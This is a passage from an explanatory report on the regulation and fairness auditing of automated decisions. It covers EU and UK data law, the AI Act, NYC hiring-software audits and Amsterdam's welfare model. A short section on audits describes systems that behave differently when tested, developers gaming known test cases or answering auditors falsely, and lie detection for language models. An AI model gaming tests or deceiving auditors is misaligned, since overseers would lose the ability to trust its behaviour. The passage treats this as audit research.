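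The Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA's score was a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that, under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA's scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of Article 22's exceptions covers it. The German court doubted that Germany's law on credit scoring provides one, because it regulates how companies use scores and not how agencies produce them.

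The ruling places the decision earlier, at the point when SCHUFA's software calculates the score. A bank employee may still read the score and click "refuse", but by then the outcome is nearly always fixed. The test is how much the lender relies on the score in practice, so the same score could be a decision at one bank and only advice at another. An agency cannot tell from its own calculations whether its score will count as a decision.

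The Court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for it to count as a decision. Relying on it in "almost all cases" is enough, but the professionals in the European Commission's experiment followed their model much less closely than that. A score with so little influence would probably not count as a decision, even if its bias still affected whom they chose. Article 22 therefore mostly does not cover software that influences human judgement without replacing it.

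### What explanation a person can demand

Article 15 of the GDPR also entitles people who face an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet rated her as too great a risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent even suggested that her credit was good.

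An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was owed more information, but the agency sent nothing further and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. She sued again. The second court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the agency should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check these disclosures.

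The Court of Justice held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", however complex they are. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so that the person can see which of their data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation meets this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the customer might learn that the same record with a different address would have passed. The judgment leaves open the technical question of whether such statements describe the model faithfully.

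An agency can still object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, but claiming secrecy is not enough. It must show the secret to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest against the person's (Arthur Cox, law firm briefing, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, 2025). The process can still be slow, as the Court's answer came more than five years after the Austrian ruling in the customer's favour.

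Regulators and courts have begun to use the reasoning in both judgments. PPC Land lists an Austrian decision of September 2025 against automated credit indicators, a German court's order two months later that SCHUFA explain individual scores, and a Berlin ruling in August 2026 against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the prohibition with a list of conditions for automated decisions, and making clear that a company may automate a decision that a person could have made, which would have helped Uber. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among the member states dropped the idea. The Council, which represents those states, published its position in June 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted one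 when the law firm NautaDutilh reviewed the proposal in its own *The Digital Omnibus*. The existing article stays in force until the Council and Parliament agree on a change.

### Britain's change of 5 February 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Mondaq (2026), which republishes law firms' commentary, describes the change as a move from prohibiting automated decisions to permitting them with safeguards.

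Under the new Articles 22A to 22D in the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers may define meaningful involvement for particular kinds of case by regulation. If the software uses sensitive data, the restrictions remain close to the old ones.

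For other significant decisions, the organisation may let software decide alone only if it gives the person information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

A British platform could therefore now suspend a driver automatically over low ratings. It would have to tell the driver and provide a person to review the suspension, so the failure to inform found by the Dutch authority would still be unlawful. But the driver could lose income while waiting, and the new articles set no deadline for the review, although ministers may add one. Software may not decide alone to suspend a driver for fraud if the platform relies on a new legal basis covering purposes such as detecting crime, but the platform could probably avoid this limit by relying on a different one.

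Much depends on what the ICO, the data protection regulator, accepts as meaningful human involvement. Its draft guidance, open for comment from 31 March to 29 May 2026, calls for an active review before a decision takes effect. The ICO said the final version would follow in the summer, but it was still unpublished in August. Since 12 May the ICO has also been legally required to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Mondaq expects the code to take effect in 2027 and notes that courts will have to take it into account, which makes it stronger than guidance.

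The definition matters in recruitment, where the ICO found that many employers who used automated hiring tools were probably making solely automated decisions, and that several did not realise or admit it. An employer who believes that a person is deciding will not offer candidates the safeguards, and the candidates will have no reason to ask for them. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) reports that the ICO expects regular testing and monthly reviews for bias.

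The British approach has some merit. If hurried reviewers add little, forcing companies to employ them does little for fairness, and a review for people who object directs effort to cases where someone has noticed a problem. But a rejected applicant who never learns what the software got wrong may not object, and the reviewer may be just as ready to agree with the software after the decision as before it.

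### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers some of the same decisions by placing duties on the companies that build "high-risk" AI systems, whether or not a person makes the final decision. High-risk systems include those used to recruit and manage workers, assess credit and decide who receives public benefits.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision, but when software identifies people remotely, for example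 by their faces, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so it would help an applicant whom a human recruiter rejected after reading a score. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

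Most of this is not yet in force. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The law firm Orrick summarizes the new dates in *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that certain EU product laws cover |
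| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for systems intended for public authorities |

A system put on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the duties unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A company could therefore buy a recruitment tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the new safeguards, but a public authority could not.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 already applies, but an applicant who relied on it today would probably fail. It covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postpones the chapter that defines those systems and sets the duties for them. The rest of the Act, apart from listed exceptions, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

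The AI Act also leaves out software that follows only rules people have written, such as a benefits system that stops payments after two missed appointments or a platform's program that compares ratings with a fixed cut-off. Article 22 of the GDPR covers both, because it depends on what happens to the person and not on the technology.

### Two American approaches

The United States has no general federal law equivalent to Article 22. PPC Land mentions a proposed federal law, the SECURE Data Act, that would require companies to disclose the profiling behind decisions about health care, housing or employment and let people opt out.

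California's privacy agency has gone further, with rules that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. They cover software that fully or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, health care, employment and contract work. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the software's output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The business must tell people about the software in advance, explain its use on request, and generally let them opt out, though it need not offer an opt-out if they can appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. As in Britain, software may decide alone by default, but Californians may be able to refuse before the decision is made.

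American credit law is older and simpler. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. This applies whether a person or a machine refused, so a lender cannot escape the rule by adding a reviewer, and the question of who really decided, which took SCHUFA to the EU's highest court, does not arise. But the Act does not give the applicant a right to have a person reconsider the case.

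### Why emergency braking falls outside

An emergency brake can affect a pedestrian far more than a refused loan affects an applicant, so Article 22 doesn't exclude it for having too minor an effect. The definition of profiling also comes close to covering braking software, because it includes using personal data to predict someone's "behaviour, location or movements", and the software has to predict where a pedestrian will walk.

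Article 22 of the GDPR probably doesn't apply to a car's emergency brake. Personal data means information about someone who can be identified, and the brake labels a shape as a pedestrian without working out who it is. The GDPR's preamble describes decisions that evaluate "personal aspects" of someone, whereas the brake evaluates a position and a speed. The British safeguards expressly cover only decisions based at least partly on personal data. The argument for applying Article 22 might be stronger if the system stored identifiable images, but EU law requires new cars to have emergency braking, so the exception for decisions that the law authorises might then apply.

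The law could apply to the same event if the event were used differently. If a car reports each emergency stop to the driver's insurer, and the insurer's software raises the premium after the third, that software is evaluating an identifiable person's behaviour. The driver can demand that a person review the increase if it is large enough, but the pedestrian for whom the car stopped late still can't demand a review.

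The AI Act does not fill the gap. Its 2026 amendment limits "safety components" to those with a health or safety purpose, and a learned pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes still qualifies. But the Act lists vehicles among the products to which most of its duties do not apply directly. The Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The amendment moved machinery to the same list to avoid overlapping rules, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, so robots and factory machines will now receive similar treatment.

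That leaves product law, which regulates the car and not each decision it makes. European authorities approve a model before manufacturers can sell it, while American manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator can order a recall. Both approaches rely mainly on how the car performs against dummies on a track. An injured pedestrian may be able to sue for compensation but has no right to know what the software detected, to have anyone reconsider how it treated them, or even to learn that the car had automatic braking.

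### Is the difference justified?

The strongest justification for treating pedestrians differently from suspended drivers is time, and it works for the right to human intervention. Nobody can approve a car's braking before impact, and a review afterwards can't undo a broken leg, so pedestrians would gain nothing useful from a right to have a person reconsider the decision. A suspended driver can get the account back, and perhaps the lost pay too.

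Product law also requires a carmaker to meet a performance standard before it sells a car, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR did not oblige Uber to measure how often its software wrongly suspected fraud before letting the software suspend people. From December 2027 the AI Act will require accuracy and testing for high-risk systems used in employment and credit, which will bring the rules for those decisions closer to the rules for cars.

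Lack of time before a crash doesn't justify withholding information from a pedestrian afterwards. The carmaker could say when the software first detected the person, what it identified them as and when it started to brake. It could also follow the Court's suggestion in the Dun & Bradstreet case and tell a pedestrian in reflective workwear, for example, that the car would have braked earlier if they had been wearing ordinary clothes. Such information would help victims seek compensation, and many answers together could reveal a pattern that no single victim can see.

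Carmakers could object that they would have to keep more records, which would themselves be a risk to privacy. Storing images of everyone a car passes, in case one of them later asks for an explanation, is more intrusive than deleting the images at once. A reasonable compromise is to keep data only from collisions and hard braking, for a limited time. But that would leave no record of cases where the car failed to brake for someone who then jumped clear.

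The case for treating groups equally is stronger still, because it does not depend on individual rights. Regulators could add a child dummy, or one in a wheelchair, to the night-time tests. Better tests would protect even people who never learn that a car narrowly missed them and so would not know to complain. This would mean more work for carmakers, whose cars already have trouble passing the planned American tests. Regulators could require carmakers to report the results for the extra dummies before requiring the cars to pass.

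The argument that there is no time for human review should not extend to decisions that merely benefit from speed. A platform could say that a fraudulent driver will go on cheating passengers until someone reviews the case, and that only software can act at once. That may justify an automatic hold on the account for a few hours, but not one that lasts until the driver works out whom to contact.

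## How can fairness be tested when the logic cannot be read?

A platform that suspends accounts automatically should know how often it locks out innocent people, and whether this happens more to some groups than to others. A tester can find out without reading the software, by giving it cases and comparing what it does with what it should have done. The EU's AI Act offers little help with that comparison. It refers to discriminatory impacts and unfair bias, but *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act contains no measure of either.

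### Four measures

Suppose software checks accounts for fraud and suspends those it flags. Each account is either fraudulent or legitimate, and either flagged or not, so there are four counts for each group of users.

| | Flagged | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | Caught | Missed |
| Honest | False alarm | Correctly left alone |

The usual measures of fairness are ratios of these counts, which the tester works out for each group and then compares:

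- selection rate = flagged ÷ all accounts
- selection-rate ratio = one group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group
- miss rate = missed ÷ (caught + missed)
- false alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correctly left alone)
- precision = caught ÷ (caught + false alarms)

The selection-rate ratio is the easiest measure to calculate because the tester doesn't need to know who is honest. American employment regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which they generally treat a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's as evidence of harm to the group with the lower rate. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits* that the rule is not the legal test for discrimination.

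The rule was meant for benefits such as being hired, and it works badly for rare penalties. If a platform suspends 2 percent of one group and 1 percent of another, then 98 and 99 percent keep their accounts. The ratio of those shares is 0.99, which looks fair, even though people in the first group are suspended twice as often.

### Why the measures conflict

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, the risk score that Wisconsin's courts let judges consult, using records from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. The company that made COMPAS replied, also correctly, that a high score was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of high-scoring Black and white defendants went on to reoffend.

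Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with an identity that holds for any system of this kind. If *p* is the share of real cases in a group, then

false alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

The identity follows from the counts. The software catches a share (1 − miss rate) of the real cases. For each one it catches, it also flags (1 − precision)/precision harmless cases. Dividing these false alarms by the number of harmless cases gives the false alarm rate. If two groups have different values of *p* but the same precision and miss rate, their false alarm rates must differ.

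In the table, each group has 1,000 accounts, the precision is 0.8 and the miss rate is 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts | 400 (*p* = 40%) | 200 (*p* = 20%) |
| Fraudulent accounts caught | 320 | 160 |
| Honest accounts | 600 | 800 |
| Honest accounts suspended | 80 | 40 |
| False alarm rate | 13.3% | 5% |

An honest user in group A is more than twice as likely to lose an account as one in group B, although the software misses the same share of fraud in both groups and its precision (the share of its flags that are correct) is also the same. The platform could try to cut group A's false alarm rate to 5 percent, or 30 people. If the software still caught 320 of the group's 400 fraudsters, its precision for group A would rise to 91 percent, which would require better information about group A than about group B. If precision stayed at 80 percent, the software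 could catch only 120 of the 400 fraudsters, missing 70 percent.

In Broward County, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. By the identity, a score with equal precision and equal miss rates for both groups would have had a false alarm rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because the score missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

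The conflict disappears if *p* is the same for both groups or the software makes no false alarms. It also depends on measuring *p* correctly, which is hard when the evidence of a real case is an earlier human decision. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's recorded *p* is too high, and a false alarm rate that seems to follow from the arithmetic may be partly due to the policing.

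Chouldechova also showed how unequal false alarm rates lead to unequal harm. If every flag brings the same penalty, the average difference in penalty between innocent people in two groups is that penalty multiplied by the difference in false alarm rates. If a suspension lasts ten days, honest users lose an average of 1.3 days of work in group A and half a day in group B.

### Which measure for a brake, and which for a suspension?

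For an emergency brake, the miss rate is the right measure to compare between groups of pedestrians, because false alarms harm motorists, whoever the pedestrian was. A selection-rate ratio would be misleading because children may step into the road more often than adults, and a good brake would then act for them more often. Precision would be misleading too, because it varies with how often each group steps out, even if the software detects everyone equally well.

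A brake can also partly fail. Hitting the dummy at 11 km/h is better than hitting it at 35 km/h, so testers learn more from each run if they record the impact speed as well as whether the car hit the dummy.

For account suspensions, the false alarm rate is the better measure of fairness to users because it gives an honest person's chance of losing an account. It is also harder to estimate, because a platform seldom knows who is honest. The platform can estimate precision by investigating the accounts it suspends, but to estimate the false alarm rate and the share of fraud it misses, it must also investigate a random sample of the accounts it left alone. If one in 200 of those is fraudulent, checking 1,000 will find only about five. The estimate of precision can also be biased if the platform treats everyone who doesn't appeal as guilty, because some groups may appeal less often than others.

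An employer has less evidence, since it never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. This is one reason audits of hiring software rely on selection rates. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates a reasonable aim in hiring and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 Americans about automated decisions on medical insurance, hiring, prison sentences or mortgages, and had them trade fairness against accuracy, privacy or security. Their choices depended heavily on the setting, and they often regarded an unfair result as an inaccurate one. The survey did not ask them to choose between error rates, so whoever designs a fairness test must still make that choice. The designer should choose the measure before seeing any results, because otherwise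 it is easy to publish whichever one comes out equal across groups.

### How many trials

A test with too few trials can miss a large gap. The number needed in each group to tell a rate *a* from a rate *b* is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choice of a 5 percent chance of reporting a gap where there is none (the significance level) and an 80 percent chance of finding a gap that exists (the power).

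| Rates to tell apart | Trials per group |
|---|---|
| 24% and 44% | about 85 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 0.5% and 1% | about 4,700 |
| 5% and 6% | about 8,200 |

The gap in the first row is close to the one Li and colleagues found between adults and children in camera images, which is why their study could detect it so easily. The gap in the second row is a more likely target for tests of a car on sale. If a track run takes ten minutes to prepare and drive, 430 runs with each of two dummies take 143 hours, or about 18 working days, for one car at one speed in one kind of light.

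Only real cases count as trials when measuring a miss rate, so a platform comparing miss rates between groups needs about 430 known fraudsters from each group, however many honest users it has.

A system can pass every test and still have a substantial failure rate if the tests are few. If a system fails at a rate *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *r* gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, which is close to 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent. For very small numbers of trials, the exact formula is more accurate. The Toyota Camry avoided AAA's dummy in all five night-time runs, but on that evidence alone it could still hit the dummy 45 percent of the time.

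Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the cases that matter. Four hundred runs with the same dummy on the same track give a precise estimate for that dummy but little evidence about a woman pushing a pram. Testing many groups can also produce false gaps. At the 5 percent level, a tester who makes 20 comparisons between groups that do not differ should expect to find about one gap by chance. The tester can guard against this by running a new test on any gap the first one finds, or by setting a stricter level from the start.

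### Changing one trait at a time

A tester can learn more from each trial by using paired tests, in which two cases are identical except for one trait. To test software that screens job applications, for example, the tester submits the same CV twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. If the software always gives the same answer to the same input, any difference in the result must come from the name.

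Suppose a tester submits 1,000 pairs of CVs, each pair identical except that one applicant is a woman and the other a man. The software rejects both CVs in 170 pairs, only the woman's in 30, only the man's in 10 and neither in the rest. It has rejected 200 women and 180 men. If the men and women had been unrelated applicants, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Pairing the CVs gives much stronger evidence of unequal treatment, because the 40 pairs with different decisions split 30 to 10, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven well under 1 percent of the time.

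A paired test that changes only the name can miss software that disadvantages a group through other details, such as address, school or a gap in employment. If the software ignores names but marks down applicants from poorer districts, the test will find nothing. Illinois lawmakers sought to address this problem by barring employers from using zip codes as a stand-in for protected characteristics in AI-assisted decisions, a ban in force since January 2026, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Testers can change the address too, but they must then decide which differences between people to treat as part of the protected trait and which as fair grounds for a decision.

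Automatic braking software is hard to test this way on a real road because no two people cross identically. The Portland crossing experiment came close to matching them by training its pedestrians to behave alike. In a simulator, an engineer can replay one street with the same light, speed and walking path, replace an adult pedestrian with a child or a wheelchair user, and run thousands of pairs overnight.

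Li and colleagues describe two tools that test driving software. DeepTest changes real images to imitate camera disturbances, and DeepRoad generates new road scenes. These tools look for errors in general, while fairness research has mostly used tables of data such as credit records. Simulation's weakness is realism, because a detector may react differently to a computer-drawn child than to a real one. An engineer can check this by repeating some simulated scenes on a track and seeing whether the detector fails in the same ones.

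### How much an auditor gets to see

All of these are black-box tests if the tester sees only inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access from three other kinds.

| Access | What the auditor can see | What it adds to a fairness test |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Error rates and paired tests |
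| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the score behind a yes or no | How close each case came to the threshold |
| White-box | The whole model, which the auditor can also retrain | Whether the model has an internal representation of a trait such as sex |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, documents, code, internal test results | Where a bias came from, and whether the developer knew |

External researchers usually have only black-box access, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), while a developer's own staff may see everything. For the most advanced AI models, even black-box access often depends on the developer's goodwill, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

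There is a good case for starting with black-box testing, which needs only a system's inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs, because it yields evidence about the actual system, works for any kind of model and exposes fewer secrets. Software is also easier to test this way than people are. A tester can submit the same application to a program thousands of times, while a loan officer would soon notice the repetition.

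Casper and colleagues object that nobody can try every possible input, so a black-box auditor finds only the failures that the chosen inputs trigger. A system can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. For stronger evidence, they suggest looking inside the model. For instance, if an auditor cannot infer a user's politics from a language model's internal activity, the model is unlikely to flatter users according to their politics. The same check would work for sex or ethnic origin, but it can only provide evidence that a model does not use a trait, because finding the trait inside the model does not prove that the model uses it.

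For the narrower task of measuring a gap between groups, the newest evidence favours testing a model through its outputs over looking inside it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small models on artificial data, each with a different gap between two groups' average predictions. They had an auditing program estimate each gap, varying the program's size, the number of questions it could ask and how much of the model's interior it could see. With a reasonably large auditing program, asking more questions (up to 100) cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so it can be estimated from the outputs alone.

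The result was different in another experiment, where the developer cheated by answering some of the auditor's questions with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no outputs did no better than chance at spotting the false answers, however many questions it asked. Seeing the underlying score helped, as did seeing the model's internal layers, but detection was still fairly weak. On average, the auditor ranked a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one about 69 percent of the time.

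The experiments used tiny models with five inputs and measured fairness as a gap in predictions, which can be checked without knowing the right answers. Measuring a miss rate also requires the right answer for each case, which auditors can't get by running more queries or inspecting the model. Even so, the experiments suggest a sensible compromise in which a company that wants to protect its trade secrets could let auditors run a very large number of queries instead of inspecting the model, provided there is an independent check that the answers come from the real system.

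Companies reasonably fear leaks. To address this, Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their analyses on the company's own servers without copying the model, or work in a secure room on its premises. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities.

### Missing traits, staged answers and new versions

The most common obstacle to comparing groups is not knowing who belongs to them, because many organisations never ask or are afraid to. Testers sometimes guess from appearance instead. The two annotators who did this for Li and colleagues agreed closely with each other, but both could still have been wrong.

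Gerchick and colleagues show how to calculate the range within which a selection-rate ratio must lie when some people's traits are unknown. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance to an interview, so the ratio for women is 0.8. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women, the ratio would be 0.53 with none advancing (40 of 150 women) and 1.2 with all advancing (90 of 150). These extremes are unlikely, but reporting 0.8 assumes that the 50 applicants resemble the others, and people who decline to state their sex or race may well have a reason.

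A system may also behave differently under test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did so until 2015, when regulators exposed software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only while the test lasted. Test results can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know which cases a test contains can correct the model's answers to those cases and leave the underlying flaw in place. The results of a black-box audit are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice only if the auditor tests the same system that the public encounters, although *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts this match as an advantage of such audits. Testers can make a match more likely by keeping their cases secret, changing them each time and comparing the results with a sample of real decisions.

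Reading a model's interior is not yet a dependable way to catch deceit either. Goyal and colleagues also trained programs to detect lies by large language models. With full access, the programs ranked lies above honest answers 99 percent of the time for the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 67 percent of the time for other kinds.

A test result applies to one version of the software. A carmaker can replace the pedestrian detector in a million cars overnight, and a platform can move a threshold in a minute. Either change may alter the error rates for some groups while leaving the average the same. Testers should therefore record the version they tested, and developers should rerun a fixed set of group tests before each release. Monitoring results in use is a further safeguard, because an unchanged system can become unfair when the people it judges change.

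### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City requires outcome testing by law. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor must calculate the selection-rate ratio, which the law calls the impact ratio, by sex, race and combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

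Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and by November 2024 had found 116 audits, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2 percent of the 500 largest American companies had one, although nearly all of those companies use software to handle applications. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. When an employer posts nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law, and *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this problem.

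The published audits were hard to interpret. In 53 percent of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8, always in a comparison that involved race. In 54 percent, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the city's definition requires. In 83 percent, some applicants' sex or race was missing. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for the missing people in the way described above, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resembled the rest, 28 percent could have been below 0.8.

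Some audits did not use data from real applicants. The city allows "test data" where an employer has too few records, and sets no requirements for it. One auditor had used scores from a random number generator. Random scores do not depend on an applicant's group, so such an audit is bound to look fair whatever the tool does.

Pooling data is a subtler fault. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports that the city lets an auditor combine records from several employers and different jobs, and that the city's worked example seems to merge them all. The invented figures below show what merging can hide.

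| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 80 of 100 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Office jobs | 80 of 400 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 160 of 500 (32%) | 255 of 500 (51%) | 1.59 |

Women do worse than men in both kinds of job but far better in the combined figures, because most women applied for the jobs that are easier to get.

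The law's measure for tools that give scores has a similar weakness, because it compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5 percent could reject nearly every applicant from one group, and the audit would not detect this as long as half of that group scored above the median.

*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), confirms that the law requires no particular action after an audit, even if the result is bad, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. The guidance also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. These groups are often Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. Auditors may not infer missing traits, which protects applicants from having a race assigned to them but leaves auditors no permitted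 way to fill gaps in the data.

The State Comptroller, New York's official auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's telephone line to complain about hiring tools, and 75 percent never reached the department. National Law Review reports that the department had received very few complaints and had not looked into why. Candidates can hardly complain about a missing audit if the employer has not told them about the tool.

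The department accepted most of the recommendations. In September 2026 it announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). These staff could fix the mechanical faults, such as ratios above 1 and random data, fairly quickly. Getting employers to admit that the law covers them will be harder, because publishing a poor ratio carries a risk. In December 2025 New York State wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effect, whatever the employer intended. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns employers about relying on a tool whose data show such an effect. An employer might sensibly respond by fixing the tool, or by deciding that the law doesn't cover it and publishing nothing.

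Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices to candidates but not bias audits. Courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when someone sues, which gives employers a reason to test well, but applicants have no test figures to look at unless a case reaches court.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam instead tested a model on real cases before relying on it. The city developed the model, called Smart Check, to help choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate. On paper, it had nearly everything that critics of such systems ask for. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide. The Digital Speaker's blog post *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* describes the model as an explainable boosting machine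 that used 15 criteria, none of them a sensitive trait. People can see how much each criterion adds to the score in this type of model, so its logic was unusually open.

Tests before the launch still showed bias against migrants and men. The city's developers reweighted the training data, counting some past cases more heavily than others so that the model would learn less from lopsided records. They then tried the corrected model on live applications. Some bias remained, now including bias against women, according to a project summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The blog post reports that the model had also become biased against Dutch nationals. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city concluded that the model was neither fair nor effective. It dropped the model, and the register gives September 2023 as the end date.

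These details are public because the city gave several versions of the model, and data on how it had judged real applicants, to MIT Technology Review (2025), the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Reweighting corrects an imbalance in past records, but next year's applicants may not resemble the people in those records. Some of the apparent shift from one group to another may also have been noise, because a pilot is small and a group's error rate can vary widely by chance when the sample includes only a few dozen of its members.

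Stopping was still the right decision. A city that cannot tell whether its model is biased against women has no good reason to let it choose whom to investigate, particularly if the model is no better than staff at finding wrongful claims. Amsterdam could stop easily because the model was still on trial and staff could go on choosing cases as before. Stopping would be much harder for a platform that has already dismissed its reviewers or a carmaker whose cars are on the road.

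## What can an explanation show, and what can it hide?

Outcome tests can show that a system treats two groups differently, but a refused applicant also wants to know why they were refused, and a developer needs to know what to fix. Software can now produce an explanation for almost any model's decisions. These explanations help some people, but they are weaker evidence of fairness than they appear to be.

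### Secret rules and complex ones

Suppose a ride-hailing platform suspends every driver whose average rating falls below 4.5. The rule is simple, but drivers cannot know it if the platform keeps it secret. A pedestrian detector can have the opposite problem. Even if its developer published every number in the model and every training image, nobody could read off why it missed a particular child.

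The remedy for secrecy is disclosure, if necessary only to a court or regulator. Disclosure does little when a rule is too complex to understand, which is the problem explanation software addresses. When the rule is simple, the software is a poor substitute for disclosing it. A platform that sends drivers a chart of "factors affecting your account" gives them a vague answer when it could have given them the rule itself. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) adds that accountability requires more than providing information, because people must also be able to question the reasoning behind a decision.

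### Dividing a score among the facts

Feature attribution is a kind of explanation that gives each fact about a person a share of the responsibility for the result. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known version, SHAP. It is based on a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each member gets the average of what they add on joining, across every order in which the team could have assembled.

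In this invented example, a lender's model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay.

| Income | Missed payments | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 80% |
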